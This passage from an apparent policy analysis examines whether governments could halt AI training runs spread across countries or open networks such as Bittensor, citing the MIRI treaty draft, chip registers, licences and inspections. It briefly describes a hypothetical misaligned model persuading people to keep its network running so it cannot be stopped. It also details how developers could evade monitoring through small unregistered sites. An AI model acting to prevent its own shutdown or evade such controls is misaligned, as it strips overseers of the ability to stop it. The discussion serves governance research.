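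But this works only if the rule counts each data centre separately. The EU's AI Act counts all the computing that went into a model, so its threshold of 10²⁵ applies whether the developer used one site or forty. The US rule on remote access counts linked data centres together. If a single company runs the training and keeps proper records, better drafting solves most of the problem. Ball was not very worried that the leading developers would hide their runs, and thought more about "some other actor". He also objected that developers need less and less computing for the same capability, but this applies just as much to training at one site.

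A reader who replied to Ball on Hyperdimensional thought the damage would go well beyond thresholds. The reader argued that chips are the easiest place to enforce any rule on AI, and that shutting off a company's data centre would be far better than jailing its employees. In a cross-border run, the home state cannot cut the power to a site abroad. If the company refuses to stop that site, the state has to rely on fines, frozen accounts and prosecutions, which are slower than a shutdown and which some governments will hesitate to use.

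## Runs on networks that no single company controls

Fines, frozen accounts and prosecutions must target a person or a company. The machines in an open network have many owners, some of them anonymous, and newcomers can replace anyone who leaves. A government that shuts down one owner's machines slows the run a little until a replacement arrives. To stop the run, it has to find something that all the owners depend on.

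### How an open network finds, checks and pays its machines

The clearest example is Covenant-72B, whose reward system ran on the Bittensor blockchain. According to Bittensor's founding document, quoted in *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), participants can "exist globally and anonymously".

A newcomer registered on the blockchain, received an identity number and trained alone on its assigned text for 20 minutes. It then uploaded its update for the validator to score.

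The validator tested only some of the updates each round, so it also kept a running rating of the peers, much like the ratings in online games. Lidin and colleagues capped the number of accepted updates at 20 per round. On average, 24.4 peers sent an update each round and the validator accepted 16.9. At least 70 identity numbers contributed over the whole run, but the number of participants may be higher because an identity number can change owners.

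The network paid its peers in tokens of its own cryptocurrency. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) describes an earlier run that trained a model with 1.2 billion weights and paid each peer according to how much its updates helped the model. For Covenant-72B, Lidin and colleagues set the rewards so that slightly more peers were active than the run could use. When a contributing peer left, another that was already training could take its place.

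An order to one participant therefore achieves very little. If a government had shut down one of the 17 contributing peers, the run would have lost about 6% of its computing power in that round and probably less in the next. Even if a third of the 24 active peers had been in one country, the other 16 could have filled nearly all the usual places, provided the validator accepted their updates.

Pluralis-8B took longer to add a new machine. Each one downloaded the weights for its stage from cloud storage, which were usually out of date by the time they arrived. It then spent 400 steps only taking in the other machines' averages, and another 100 training without affecting them. At the run's average pace, a new machine needed about eight hours to become a full participant.

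Paying strangers also gives them a reason to cheat. Long (2024), in *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, explains that networks have no efficient way to prove that a participant did its work. Two machines that both do the work correctly can get slightly different gradients from the same data because of rounding. He suggests requiring participants to put down a deposit before they contribute. The network would occasionally repeat a calculation, and anyone whose result was clearly wrong would lose the deposit.

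Suppose a contribution earns $10 and costs $8 in computing, and the network checks one in 20. An honest participant makes $2. A cheat who sends rubbish spends nothing on computing and makes, on average,

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × D

where D is the deposit in dollars. Cheating is less profitable than honest work only if D is above $150, or 75 times the honest profit. Rare checks therefore require large deposits, which could keep small participants out.

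Payments may also depend little on how well participants do the work. *Bittensor Protocol* finds, in nearly two years of data from across Bittensor, that the number of tokens a participant had locked up strongly predicted its earnings, while its performance made only a small difference.

### The No-Off Problem

Long works at Pluralis and favours such networks. In his version, which he calls Protocol Learning, participants train a model together and each receives a share of ownership in proportion to the computing they contributed. But he also describes what he considers its most serious long-term risk, the No-Off Problem.

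A few people can stop a model in a data centre by cutting the power, but no single participant can halt one that runs on a network with shared control. The model keeps running as long as the remaining machines can hold it, so stopping it requires nearly everyone to leave at about the same time.

Money makes a run harder to stop. A more capable model earns more for its owners, so they may be least willing to leave when a government is most alarmed. Stopping the run would also require potential new participants to turn down the income. Long worries mainly about a misaligned model that persuades people to keep adding machines, which he admits may seem speculative, but the financial incentive applies to any profitable run.

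Long describes one emergency measure, in which outsiders join the run repeatedly and send bad gradients until they ruin it. With the $500 deposit in the example above, a saboteur would lose $15.50 per bad contribution on average, so 10,000 bad contributions would cost $155,000, which a government could easily afford.

However, better checks against cheating also make it harder for a government to sabotage a run. Covenant-72B's validator would probably have rejected crude attempts. Long accepts that if a network could check all work almost perfectly, the only remaining option might be physical, such as disrupting the communication lines.

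### Whether openness and shared control reduce the risk

Long still concludes that Protocol Learning would make advanced AI safer overall. *Position Paper*, an abstract on the same subject, also argues that the decentralized approach reduces risk.

His argument starts from the situation today, in which a few companies train the most capable models, keep their methods secret and race each other. In Protocol Learning, the training text and methods would be public, so users could make informed judgements about a model. Contributors would decide together how to change it, and smaller countries could own part of a model instead of only buying access. Companies would have less reason to race, because the pooled machines would be more powerful than any one company's. No participant could copy the whole model and remove its safeguards, because nobody would ever hold all the weights.

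The runs so far have only some of these properties. Covenant-72B's text and methods are public, but every peer held the whole model. Covenant AI also released the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify them, so anyone with suitable hardware can remove the model's safeguards. Pluralis-8B divided the weights among its participants, but Pluralis kept the saved copies.

Long also overstates the benefit of openness when he writes that it removes the whole risk of hidden dangerous behaviour. Nobody can read a trillion tokens of training text, and researchers can't reliably predict a model's behaviour from that text anyway. He also warns in the same paper that participants might alter a model's behaviour by sending false gradients. His argument about racing depends on open networks having more computing power than the largest companies, and they have far less.

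The main difficulty is that when control really is shared, a state has nobody to send a halt order to. If someone still has the power to stop the run, the state can order them to use it, but the network then loses much of the protection against abuse of power that Long expects from shared control.

Someone has usually kept a good deal of control over these runs. Avraham and colleagues write that the Pluralis-8B run "was not decentralized" and needed the company's own machines.

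Bittensor's claim to shared control is also in dispute. Covenant AI left the network in April 2026, and Covenant AI's founder, Sam Dare, called Bittensor "decentralization theatre". According to BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor*, Dare accused Jacob Steeves, a Bittensor co-founder, of having far more control than the public believed. Covenant AI said it had lost its moderator rights and the token payments for its projects. BTC-ECHO found no independent confirmation of these claims.

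Open networks may reduce the power of a few companies, as Long argues. That benefit could outweigh the No-Off Problem, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to halt a dangerous run.

### China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining

No government seems to have tried to halt an open training run. The nearest precedent is China's ban on Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Bitcoin miners also run machines in many countries for payment in a token, and no company controls the network.

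*Geographic shift* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that China had more than three-quarters of the world's mining capacity in September 2019. That share was already falling before the ban, and was 46% in April 2021, according to ForkLog. The table shows later figures.

| Country | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 0% reported | 21.1% |
| United States | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% |
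| Kazakhstan | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% |
| Russia | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% |

The world's Bitcoin mining capacity fell by 38% in June 2021, which Rauchs says was roughly China's share just before the ban. Capacity is usually measured by the hash rate, the number of guesses that all the machines make per second. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) gives a low of 57 exahashes (billion billion guesses) per second on 27 June. By 21 December, about six months later, the rate had recovered to 194, almost its level before the ban, and in February 2022 it set a record of 248.

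Some of the recovery came from machines that their owners had moved out of China, but others apparently stayed. China's reported share jumped from zero in August to 22% in September, and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance doubts that anyone could have built so many hidden sites in a month. It thinks many miners had never stopped and had been disguising their location with foreign proxy servers. Small sites with their own electricity supply were also hard to find. The ban had a large effect at first, but it did not end Bitcoin mining, even within China.

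A similar loss would delay a training run by weeks. If a run lost 38% of its computing power with 50 days left, then without replacements it would need 81 more days to finish. If it regained the lost computing power steadily over six months, it would need about 72.

### Where the comparison fails

Mining needs almost no communication. Each machine guesses independently and sends a short message when it finds a winning number, so it can be offline in a shipping container for two months and then resume immediately. But a training peer has to keep up with the others, which in Covenant-72B meant downloading about 31 GB of updates in an average round. A hidden training site would therefore produce regular heavy traffic, which might make it easier to find than a hidden mine.

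Chinese miners could also ship their machines wherever electricity was cheap, but the B200 GPUs that Covenant-72B required are expensive, and US export controls restrict where their owners can send them.

GPU owners would also have less reason to move than the miners did. Mining machines are useless for anything else, so when China banned mining, their owners had to move, hide or scrap them. GPU owners can leave a forbidden run and rent their chips to another customer, so obeying a halt order would cost them much less than the ban cost the miners.

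In other ways, an open training run could recover faster, because it can replace the banned machines with GPUs already running in other countries. A new peer with a 500 Mbps connection could download Covenant-72B's weights, at 16 bits each, in about 40 minutes. But enough suitable GPUs might not join. Bitcoin offered well-known rewards and had a worldwide industry behind it, while Covenant-72B struggled to attract as many peers as planned.

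Bitcoin also makes its puzzles easier when machines leave, so it soon returns to its normal pace even if nobody replaces them. A training run stays slow until new machines join.

### How large an open run could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest models trained over the internet had used about one-thousandth as much computing as the largest models of the time. But the computing used to train them had grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with a recent five-fold a year for the largest models. If both trends continued, models trained over the internet would catch up in about five and a half years.

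Epoch AI doubts that they will continue for that long, because open networks may not find enough chips. It considers two earlier networks as guides to how many machines such projects can attract:

- **Folding@home.** Volunteers in this project used their computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it performed 2.43 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At that speed, a 100-day training run would use about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, similar to GPT-4.
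- **Bitcoin.** Miners' equipment and sites were worth about $30 billion. The same money would buy roughly a gigawatt of AI data centre, which could train a model with 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

Epoch AI concludes that open networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger and, with longer runs as well, could train models with 50 to 5,000 times more computation than before. It expects rapid growth to last three to six years, although if computation grew 20-fold a year, even a 5,000-fold increase would take less than three years.

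Epoch AI's comparison by cost is a better guide to how much AI computing a network like Bitcoin's could buy than Long's comparison by power, which leads him to a much more optimistic conclusion. Long compares the 17 GW of electricity that Bitcoin miners used in 2022 with the 0.24 GW needed for 350,000 H100s, the number that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024. But mining machines can't train models, and AI chips cost far more per watt.

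The runs published in 2026 don't show 20-fold growth. Epoch AI's largest examples from 2025 used up to 6 × 10²³ FLOP, so growth at that rate would have taken the record to nearly 6 × 10²⁴ by the autumn of 2026. Covenant-72B used 4.8 × 10²³ and Pluralis-8B about 2.6 × 10²². If computing for the largest AI models kept growing five-fold a year, the gap between them and the largest run on these networks has widened from about 1,000-fold to more than 3,000-fold. A single large run could still restore the trend, since there are few runs on these networks and their sizes vary a lot.

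Covenant AI's network also seems to have been smaller than Epoch AI thought. Epoch AI put its speed at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. But an average round took at least 20 minutes, and in that time 16.9 peers each trained for 30 steps of about 393,000 tokens. That works out to at most about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, less than a tenth of Epoch AI's figure.

At that speed, the trillion-weight model from the earlier examples would take more than 50 years to train. A network as powerful as Folding@home at its peak would need about 570 days, even if spreading the work caused no loss of efficiency. For now, a developer can't escape a halt order by training a model of that size on an open network.

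### What a state could still reach

The Fair Observer opinion piece *You Don't Need Data Centers to Win the AI Race* (2026) argues that a government can sanction or seize a data centre but not a network of millions of laptops, phones and servers. No network of that kind has trained a large model. The article describes the Pluralis-8B run as using thousands of GPUs, but Avraham and colleagues count 330 contributor machines, plus a small number run by the company. Covenant-72B had about 17 contributing peers at a time. Both runs had weak points that a government could have found.

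The most obvious target for a halt order is the company that founded the network. Volunteers training Pluralis-8B sent their weights to Pluralis's own machines, which did all the averaging and sent the result back. The company also ran the first and last stages of the model, so an order to Pluralis would have stopped the run.

An order to Covenant AI would have been less certain to stop the run. Its researchers were directing the training, but every peer had the weights. If the peers had agreed on a new leader and a validator, they could have continued training without the company.

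A government could also try to lower the price of the token that peers earn. Peers pay for chips and electricity in ordinary money, so most of them probably have to sell their tokens. A large state that banned exchanges from trading a token could push its price down for participants everywhere, including in countries where that state has no police. BTC-ECHO reported that Bittensor's token, TAO, lost about 18% of its value when Covenant AI announced its departure. A peer whose pay fell by that much would lose money if its costs had been more than 82% of its income. Peers with cheap electricity or strong faith in the token might still continue.

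If Covenant AI's accusations are true, one person at Bittensor could also cut off payments to a project. A government with power over that person could order him to do so.

A government could also target large hosts. Cloudflare stored Covenant-72B's updates, so a US order to the company would have interrupted the run until the developers began exchanging updates through another storage service, which might not have taken long. Some peers may also have rented their GPUs from cloud companies, which could close their accounts. A government would first have to identify these peers, and keep identifying new ones as they joined.

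The finished model is much harder to control. Covenant AI published the final weights of Covenant-72B and several earlier versions. A government could order websites in its territory to remove them, but it couldn't recall the copies people had already downloaded. Anyone with enough chips could also continue training from one of those copies. Even before publication, each peer had a full copy of the model on its own machines, so an order that ended the run would have left every participant with the unfinished model.

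## What would make a halt hold in several countries at once

A halt ordered by several governments holds only if the sites they can't reach, which keep training, are too slow to finish the run in a useful time. Under the delay rule, stopping a share s of the run's computing multiplies the remaining time by 1/(1 − s). A site's computing counts toward s if the site is in one of the countries ordering the halt, or if its owner obeys one of their governments.

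### How much of a run the coalition has to stop

Rahman takes a formula from Epoch AI for the longest time that a training run is worth continuing:

T = 1 ÷ (g_H + g_S + g_I)

The three rates are the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors for computing per dollar, the efficiency of training methods and spending on large runs. If a run takes longer than T, another developer can start later with better chips, better methods and more money, and still overtake it. The recent growth factors are 1.37, 3 and 3.5, which give a T of about 137 days. Under a strict international agreement, Rahman expects much slower growth and a T of about 740 days.

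The table applies the delay rule to a 100-day run that a coalition halts on day 50.

| Share the coalition stops | Remaining time multiplied by | Days still needed | Total length of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 100 | 150 days |
| 75% | 4 | 200 | 250 days |
| 95% | 20 | 1,000 | 1,050 days |

At the recent pace of progress, stopping half of the run is just enough, because the run would then take 150 days and is worth finishing only within 137. If the agreement succeeds in slowing the whole field, a halt becomes harder, because a slow run stays worth finishing for longer, up to 740 days. A coalition that controls 75% of the run would then fail, since the run would take only 250 days. It would need to control about 93%.

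The formula only measures whether a run can stay competitive. A developer that would accept a somewhat outdated model might continue anyway. The table also assumes that the remaining sites get no new chips. If sites with 5% of the run's chips doubled that number, they would need 500 days instead of 1,000, so the coalition also has to control the supply of chips.

If a run were spread in the same proportions as the world's GPU clusters, a joint halt by the United States and China would stop about 90% of it and multiply its remaining time by 10. A halt by the United States alone would multiply the remaining time by 4, and a halt by China alone would multiply it by less than 1.2.

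A developer that expected the two largest powers to order a joint halt would put its sites somewhere else, such as Europe, which has enough chips for many large runs. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, similarly argue that the danger from unmonitored chips depends on how many there are, not on their share of the total. A halt therefore needs both of those powers and other countries to take part.

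### The agreement that MIRI researchers propose

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI far more capable than humans could kill everyone. They have drafted a treaty that would stop anyone from building such an AI until it is safe, possibly for decades. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but didn't enforce the halt elsewhere, the next developer might need a couple of years to catch up.

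The draft sorts training runs by their total FLOP:

- **Above 10²⁴.** Members ban these runs.
- **From 10²² to 10²⁴.** The developer needs written approval from US and Chinese inspectors at the training site, who also check the code and have access to the data.
- **Below 10²².** Anyone may train without approval.

A lower limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to further training of existing models. Under these rules, INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B would have needed approval. DeepSeek-V3 would have used about three times the ban's threshold, and the trillion-weight run from the earlier examples would use 120 times the threshold. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, and because better methods will make future models more capable for the same FLOP.

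Members also register every cluster of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared facilities, where inspectors can monitor their use. Large data centres can stay in place and in private hands. At realistic speeds, 16 H100s would take about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unregistered cluster of that size can't do much on its own.

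Several provisions directly affect runs in more than one country. The definition of a cluster includes chips in different places that work on the same task, so a DiLoCo run would count as one cluster. Members must give 14 days' notice and wait for approval before they move AI chips, which would make it hard to ship chips abroad ahead of a halt. The draft also restricts research on distributed training that would make it possible to avoid the monitored facilities. It holds each country responsible for its part of any banned research, even if a company in one country employs someone in a second to operate chips in a third.

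A technical body could pause an approved run if monitoring revealed worrying capabilities, which comes close to an international halt order. But the United States and China could each veto the body's decisions, so either could protect its own run. The other would then have to rely on pressure or leave the agreement.

Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy AI chips from members. If one of them trained a banned model anyway, members could impose sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or bomb its data centres. Scher and colleagues limit such attacks to what is necessary to stop the training, but a country under attack might not see them as limited. The attacks are the riskiest part of the proposal, and a coalition that wanted to halt a single training run could leave them out.

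### Registers and the problem of small sites

A chip register lists the type, number, serial numbers and location of the chips in each cluster. Governments could build one without new technology by using sales records, mandatory reports, electricity use and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They could track each new chip from the factory until someone installs it.

Existing chips are harder to find in smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think governments can easily find a cluster of 100,000 chips and probably one of 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. A cross-border run with one large campus in each of four countries would therefore be visible from the start, and the hard part would be getting all four governments to act. Governments might not know about a run spread over hundreds of small sites.

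Rahman's study for MIRI finds that a determined developer could train models above every existing or proposed limit using only sites too small to require registration.

That finding comes from a simulator. The largest published run using this kind of method, Covenant-72B, used less than half of the 10²⁴ FLOP at which the proposed ban begins. Rahman fitted the main efficiency losses to experiments with at most 16 replicas and 16 billion weights, then extrapolated to models 10 to 300 times larger and up to 250 times as many replicas. Rahman also assumes that the developer has enough good training text, is willing to train for up to two years and never has to wait for a late site. Rahman considers the general finding robust but the exact figures very uncertain above 10²⁶ FLOP. The conversion from loss to computing could be wrong in either direction.

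MIRI has already changed its proposal in response. Members would now also register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory, the amount in 16 H100s, according to *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). With less memory at each site, a developer would have to train a smaller model or use many more sites. The April announcement says this nearly doubles the cost of a secret run, while Rahman's full study, published in May, puts the increase at roughly 50% for a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP. Under both estimates, the developer would need about five times as many sites.

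A register also works better against a spread-out run than its size threshold suggests, because such a run is less efficient and needs more chips in total. Those chips would be harder to obtain if the register covered most of the world's supply. Older chips are the main weakness, because some may have changed hands before anyone kept records, and a developer can combine different types in one run.

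### Location checks and licences

A register is only correct if the chips stay where their owners say they are. A location check tests this with the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server measures the delay. The chip's distance can be at most

distance = speed of light × delay ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, so a chip whose reply arrives within 4 milliseconds of a server's request is no more than 600 km from that server. A slow connection can make a chip seem further away than it is, but not closer. One server in Brussels could not show whether a chip was in Belgium, France or the Netherlands, so the check needs several servers whose ranges overlap in a small area.

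If most chips had this function, a government could find the sites of a distributed training run, and it would be a warning if a large number of chips stopped responding. But a location check doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, so a chip in its registered place could still be used to train a forbidden model.

Time-limited licences go further because they can stop the chips. Each chip runs only while it holds a valid licence, so the authority can halt a run by not renewing the licences. With 30-day licences, every chip in the run would stop within 30 days, and half of them within about 15 if the expiry dates were evenly spread. Police would not have to enter a site in any country.

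This would be the most effective tool against a cross-border run and probably the hardest to agree on. Whoever issues the licences could switch off data centres in other countries, including those that run software for hospitals or a rival's army. The MIRI draft would give a similar power to the US and Chinese members jointly, which would protect those two from each other but do little to protect everyone else.

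Rahman describes a related mechanism that lets a chip exchange data at high speed only with an approved group of other chips, and expects it to block DiLoCo. That seems doubtful unless the restriction also covers slow connections, since DiLoCo was designed for them.

None of this is ready. Rahman notes that today's chips lack these functions and that many could not get them through an update, so the gap would last as long as the current chips stay in use. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates 20 mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature, including counters on the chip that measure how much it has computed, cryptographic proof of what a run did, and built-in enforcement. Ansari estimates 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment, or five and a half to eight years in all.

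Scher and colleagues are more optimistic and expect development to take two to five years. They think governments could then add the functions to existing chips in another one or two years if they already knew where the chips were. The two estimates are not independent, since both start from the same 2024 report by Aarne and colleagues. Under either estimate, a coalition that wanted to halt a run in 2027 would not have these functions available.

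Software can already recognize training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. Ansari reports 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model, but nobody tried to fool the software in those tests. Accuracy also falls when a run is divided among several cloud companies.

### Inspectors and whistleblowers

At a declared site, inspectors can verify a halt by checking that the chips are off. Challenge inspections cover undeclared sites that a member suspects. Under the MIRI draft, the host country must open the site within 24 hours, and officials can search vehicles that leave in the meantime. Each country accepts up to 20 such inspections a year. The United States and Russia set a close precedent by inspecting each other's nuclear sites 18 times a year from 2011 to 2022.

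Twenty inspections are more than enough for a run with a few large sites, but not for one with hundreds of small sites. Rahman argues that a single site may hold evidence that leads to the others. Inspectors would still have to visit all the suspected sites at the same time, because methods such as Decoupled DiLoCo let the rest of the run continue when one site stops.

The draft also has a gap, because a challenge inspection needs the consent of both the United States and China, so either could refuse an inspection on its own territory. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country could still investigate through its own intelligence services, but it could not insist on entering.

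Whistleblowers can report violations without permission. Members would protect those who do from dismissal and prosecution, cancel any contract that forbids them to speak, and offer them and their families asylum. Rahman also recommends paying them. The US financial regulator gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the resulting penalties, and the Senate has passed a bill that would reward reports of illegal chip exports in a similar way.

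This suits spread-out runs unusually well, because somebody has to buy, install and repair the machines at every site. If each of n employees independently has a chance p of reporting the run, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each employee independently had a 1% chance of reporting a breach of the halt, the chance that at least one would report it is about 10% for 10 employees, 63% for 100 and over 99% for 500. But the chances are not independent, because colleagues may share the same loyalty or fear. In a secret state project, each employee's chance of reporting may also be close to zero.

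Rahman's ratings of the countermeasures reflect this. They are judgements and not measurements.

| Countermeasure | Against private groups | Against states |
|---|---|---|
| Chip register with location checks | High | Medium |
| Memory limit for unregistered clusters | Medium | Medium |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low |

No single measure is strong against a state. Rahman thinks the measures together would make secret runs detectable again, mainly because each one forces the developer to use more sites, money or people, which makes the run easier to detect with the other measures.

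### Mueller's objection

Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects that governing computing at this level is unrealistic. The MIRI draft does require a lot: an inventory of privately owned machines in nearly every country, foreign inspectors in data centres, and limits on what researchers may study.

A coalition doesn't have to govern all computing to make a halt hold. Very few individuals own 16 H100s, and Scher and colleagues point out that the chip supply chain is extremely narrow. It depends on TSMC and on one Dutch company, ASML, which builds the machines that print the most advanced chips. Governments already supervise some private businesses very closely. The US nuclear regulator keeps two resident inspectors at each commercial power plant, and the International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities worldwide.

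This is a good answer for a halt that lasts months or a few years. It gets weaker with time, because the computing needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. After five years at that rate, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below even the limit for monitoring. The coalition would have to watch ever smaller clusters and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and don't think it would be right, so they also want to restrict research. Ideas are much harder to count than chips, so Mueller's objection is strongest against the decades-long halt that MIRI wants.

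### How far diplomacy had got by December 2026

In September, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping took the first formal step by agreeing to a super intelligence dialogue and an incident channel (Stan 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*). "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general, so the dialogue's title doesn't mean that the two governments share MIRI's concerns. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* lists the aims as preventing misunderstandings, sharing good ways of testing advanced models, keeping human judgement in control and warning each other of serious incidents. A warning could give both governments a reason to halt a run, but the dialogue gives neither a way to make the other halt.

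The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump then announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" for AI. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he did not explain what they would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply. Neither government announced a training limit, a shared chip register or inspections.

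Trump also said that he would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad. If he did this, US developers would have fewer foreign sites to spread a run over, and a US halt order alone would reach more of their computing. The ban would not restrict foreign developers. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China still disagree about chips and export controls. A chip register would need them to cooperate on those issues. The presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

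Pressure for a slowdown has come mostly from AI companies. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for the US government to support an international effort to build tools for slowing automated AI research. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, describes how the four biggest developers endorsed a slower pace on one Saturday in September.

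On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pre-training its next flagship model by at least six weeks, until January. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that smaller research runs continue in the meantime. Amodei also called for a US law, because he thinks voluntary measures will not bind everyone. The Chinese version of the report, UA.News' *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*, adds that he would let the law forbid companies from training models beyond a certain capability without matching safeguards. A regulator would set the levels. In reply, OpenAI proposed capping how far AI may exceed human intelligence, but did not say what the government's role would be.

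A joint slowdown by competitors might also break antitrust law, and OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether it would be legal. A government order would avoid that problem. But so far the only delay with a date is one Anthropic chose for itself and can end at any time.

Some analysts think the United States could regulate its own AI companies without waiting for China to do the same. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't learn from American models and methods. If American developers slowed down, Chinese developers would have less to copy and would slow down too, so the United States would probably keep its lead. But if American developers stopped completely, Chinese developers would lose their source of new ideas but keep their chips, and they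 could eventually catch up and continue.
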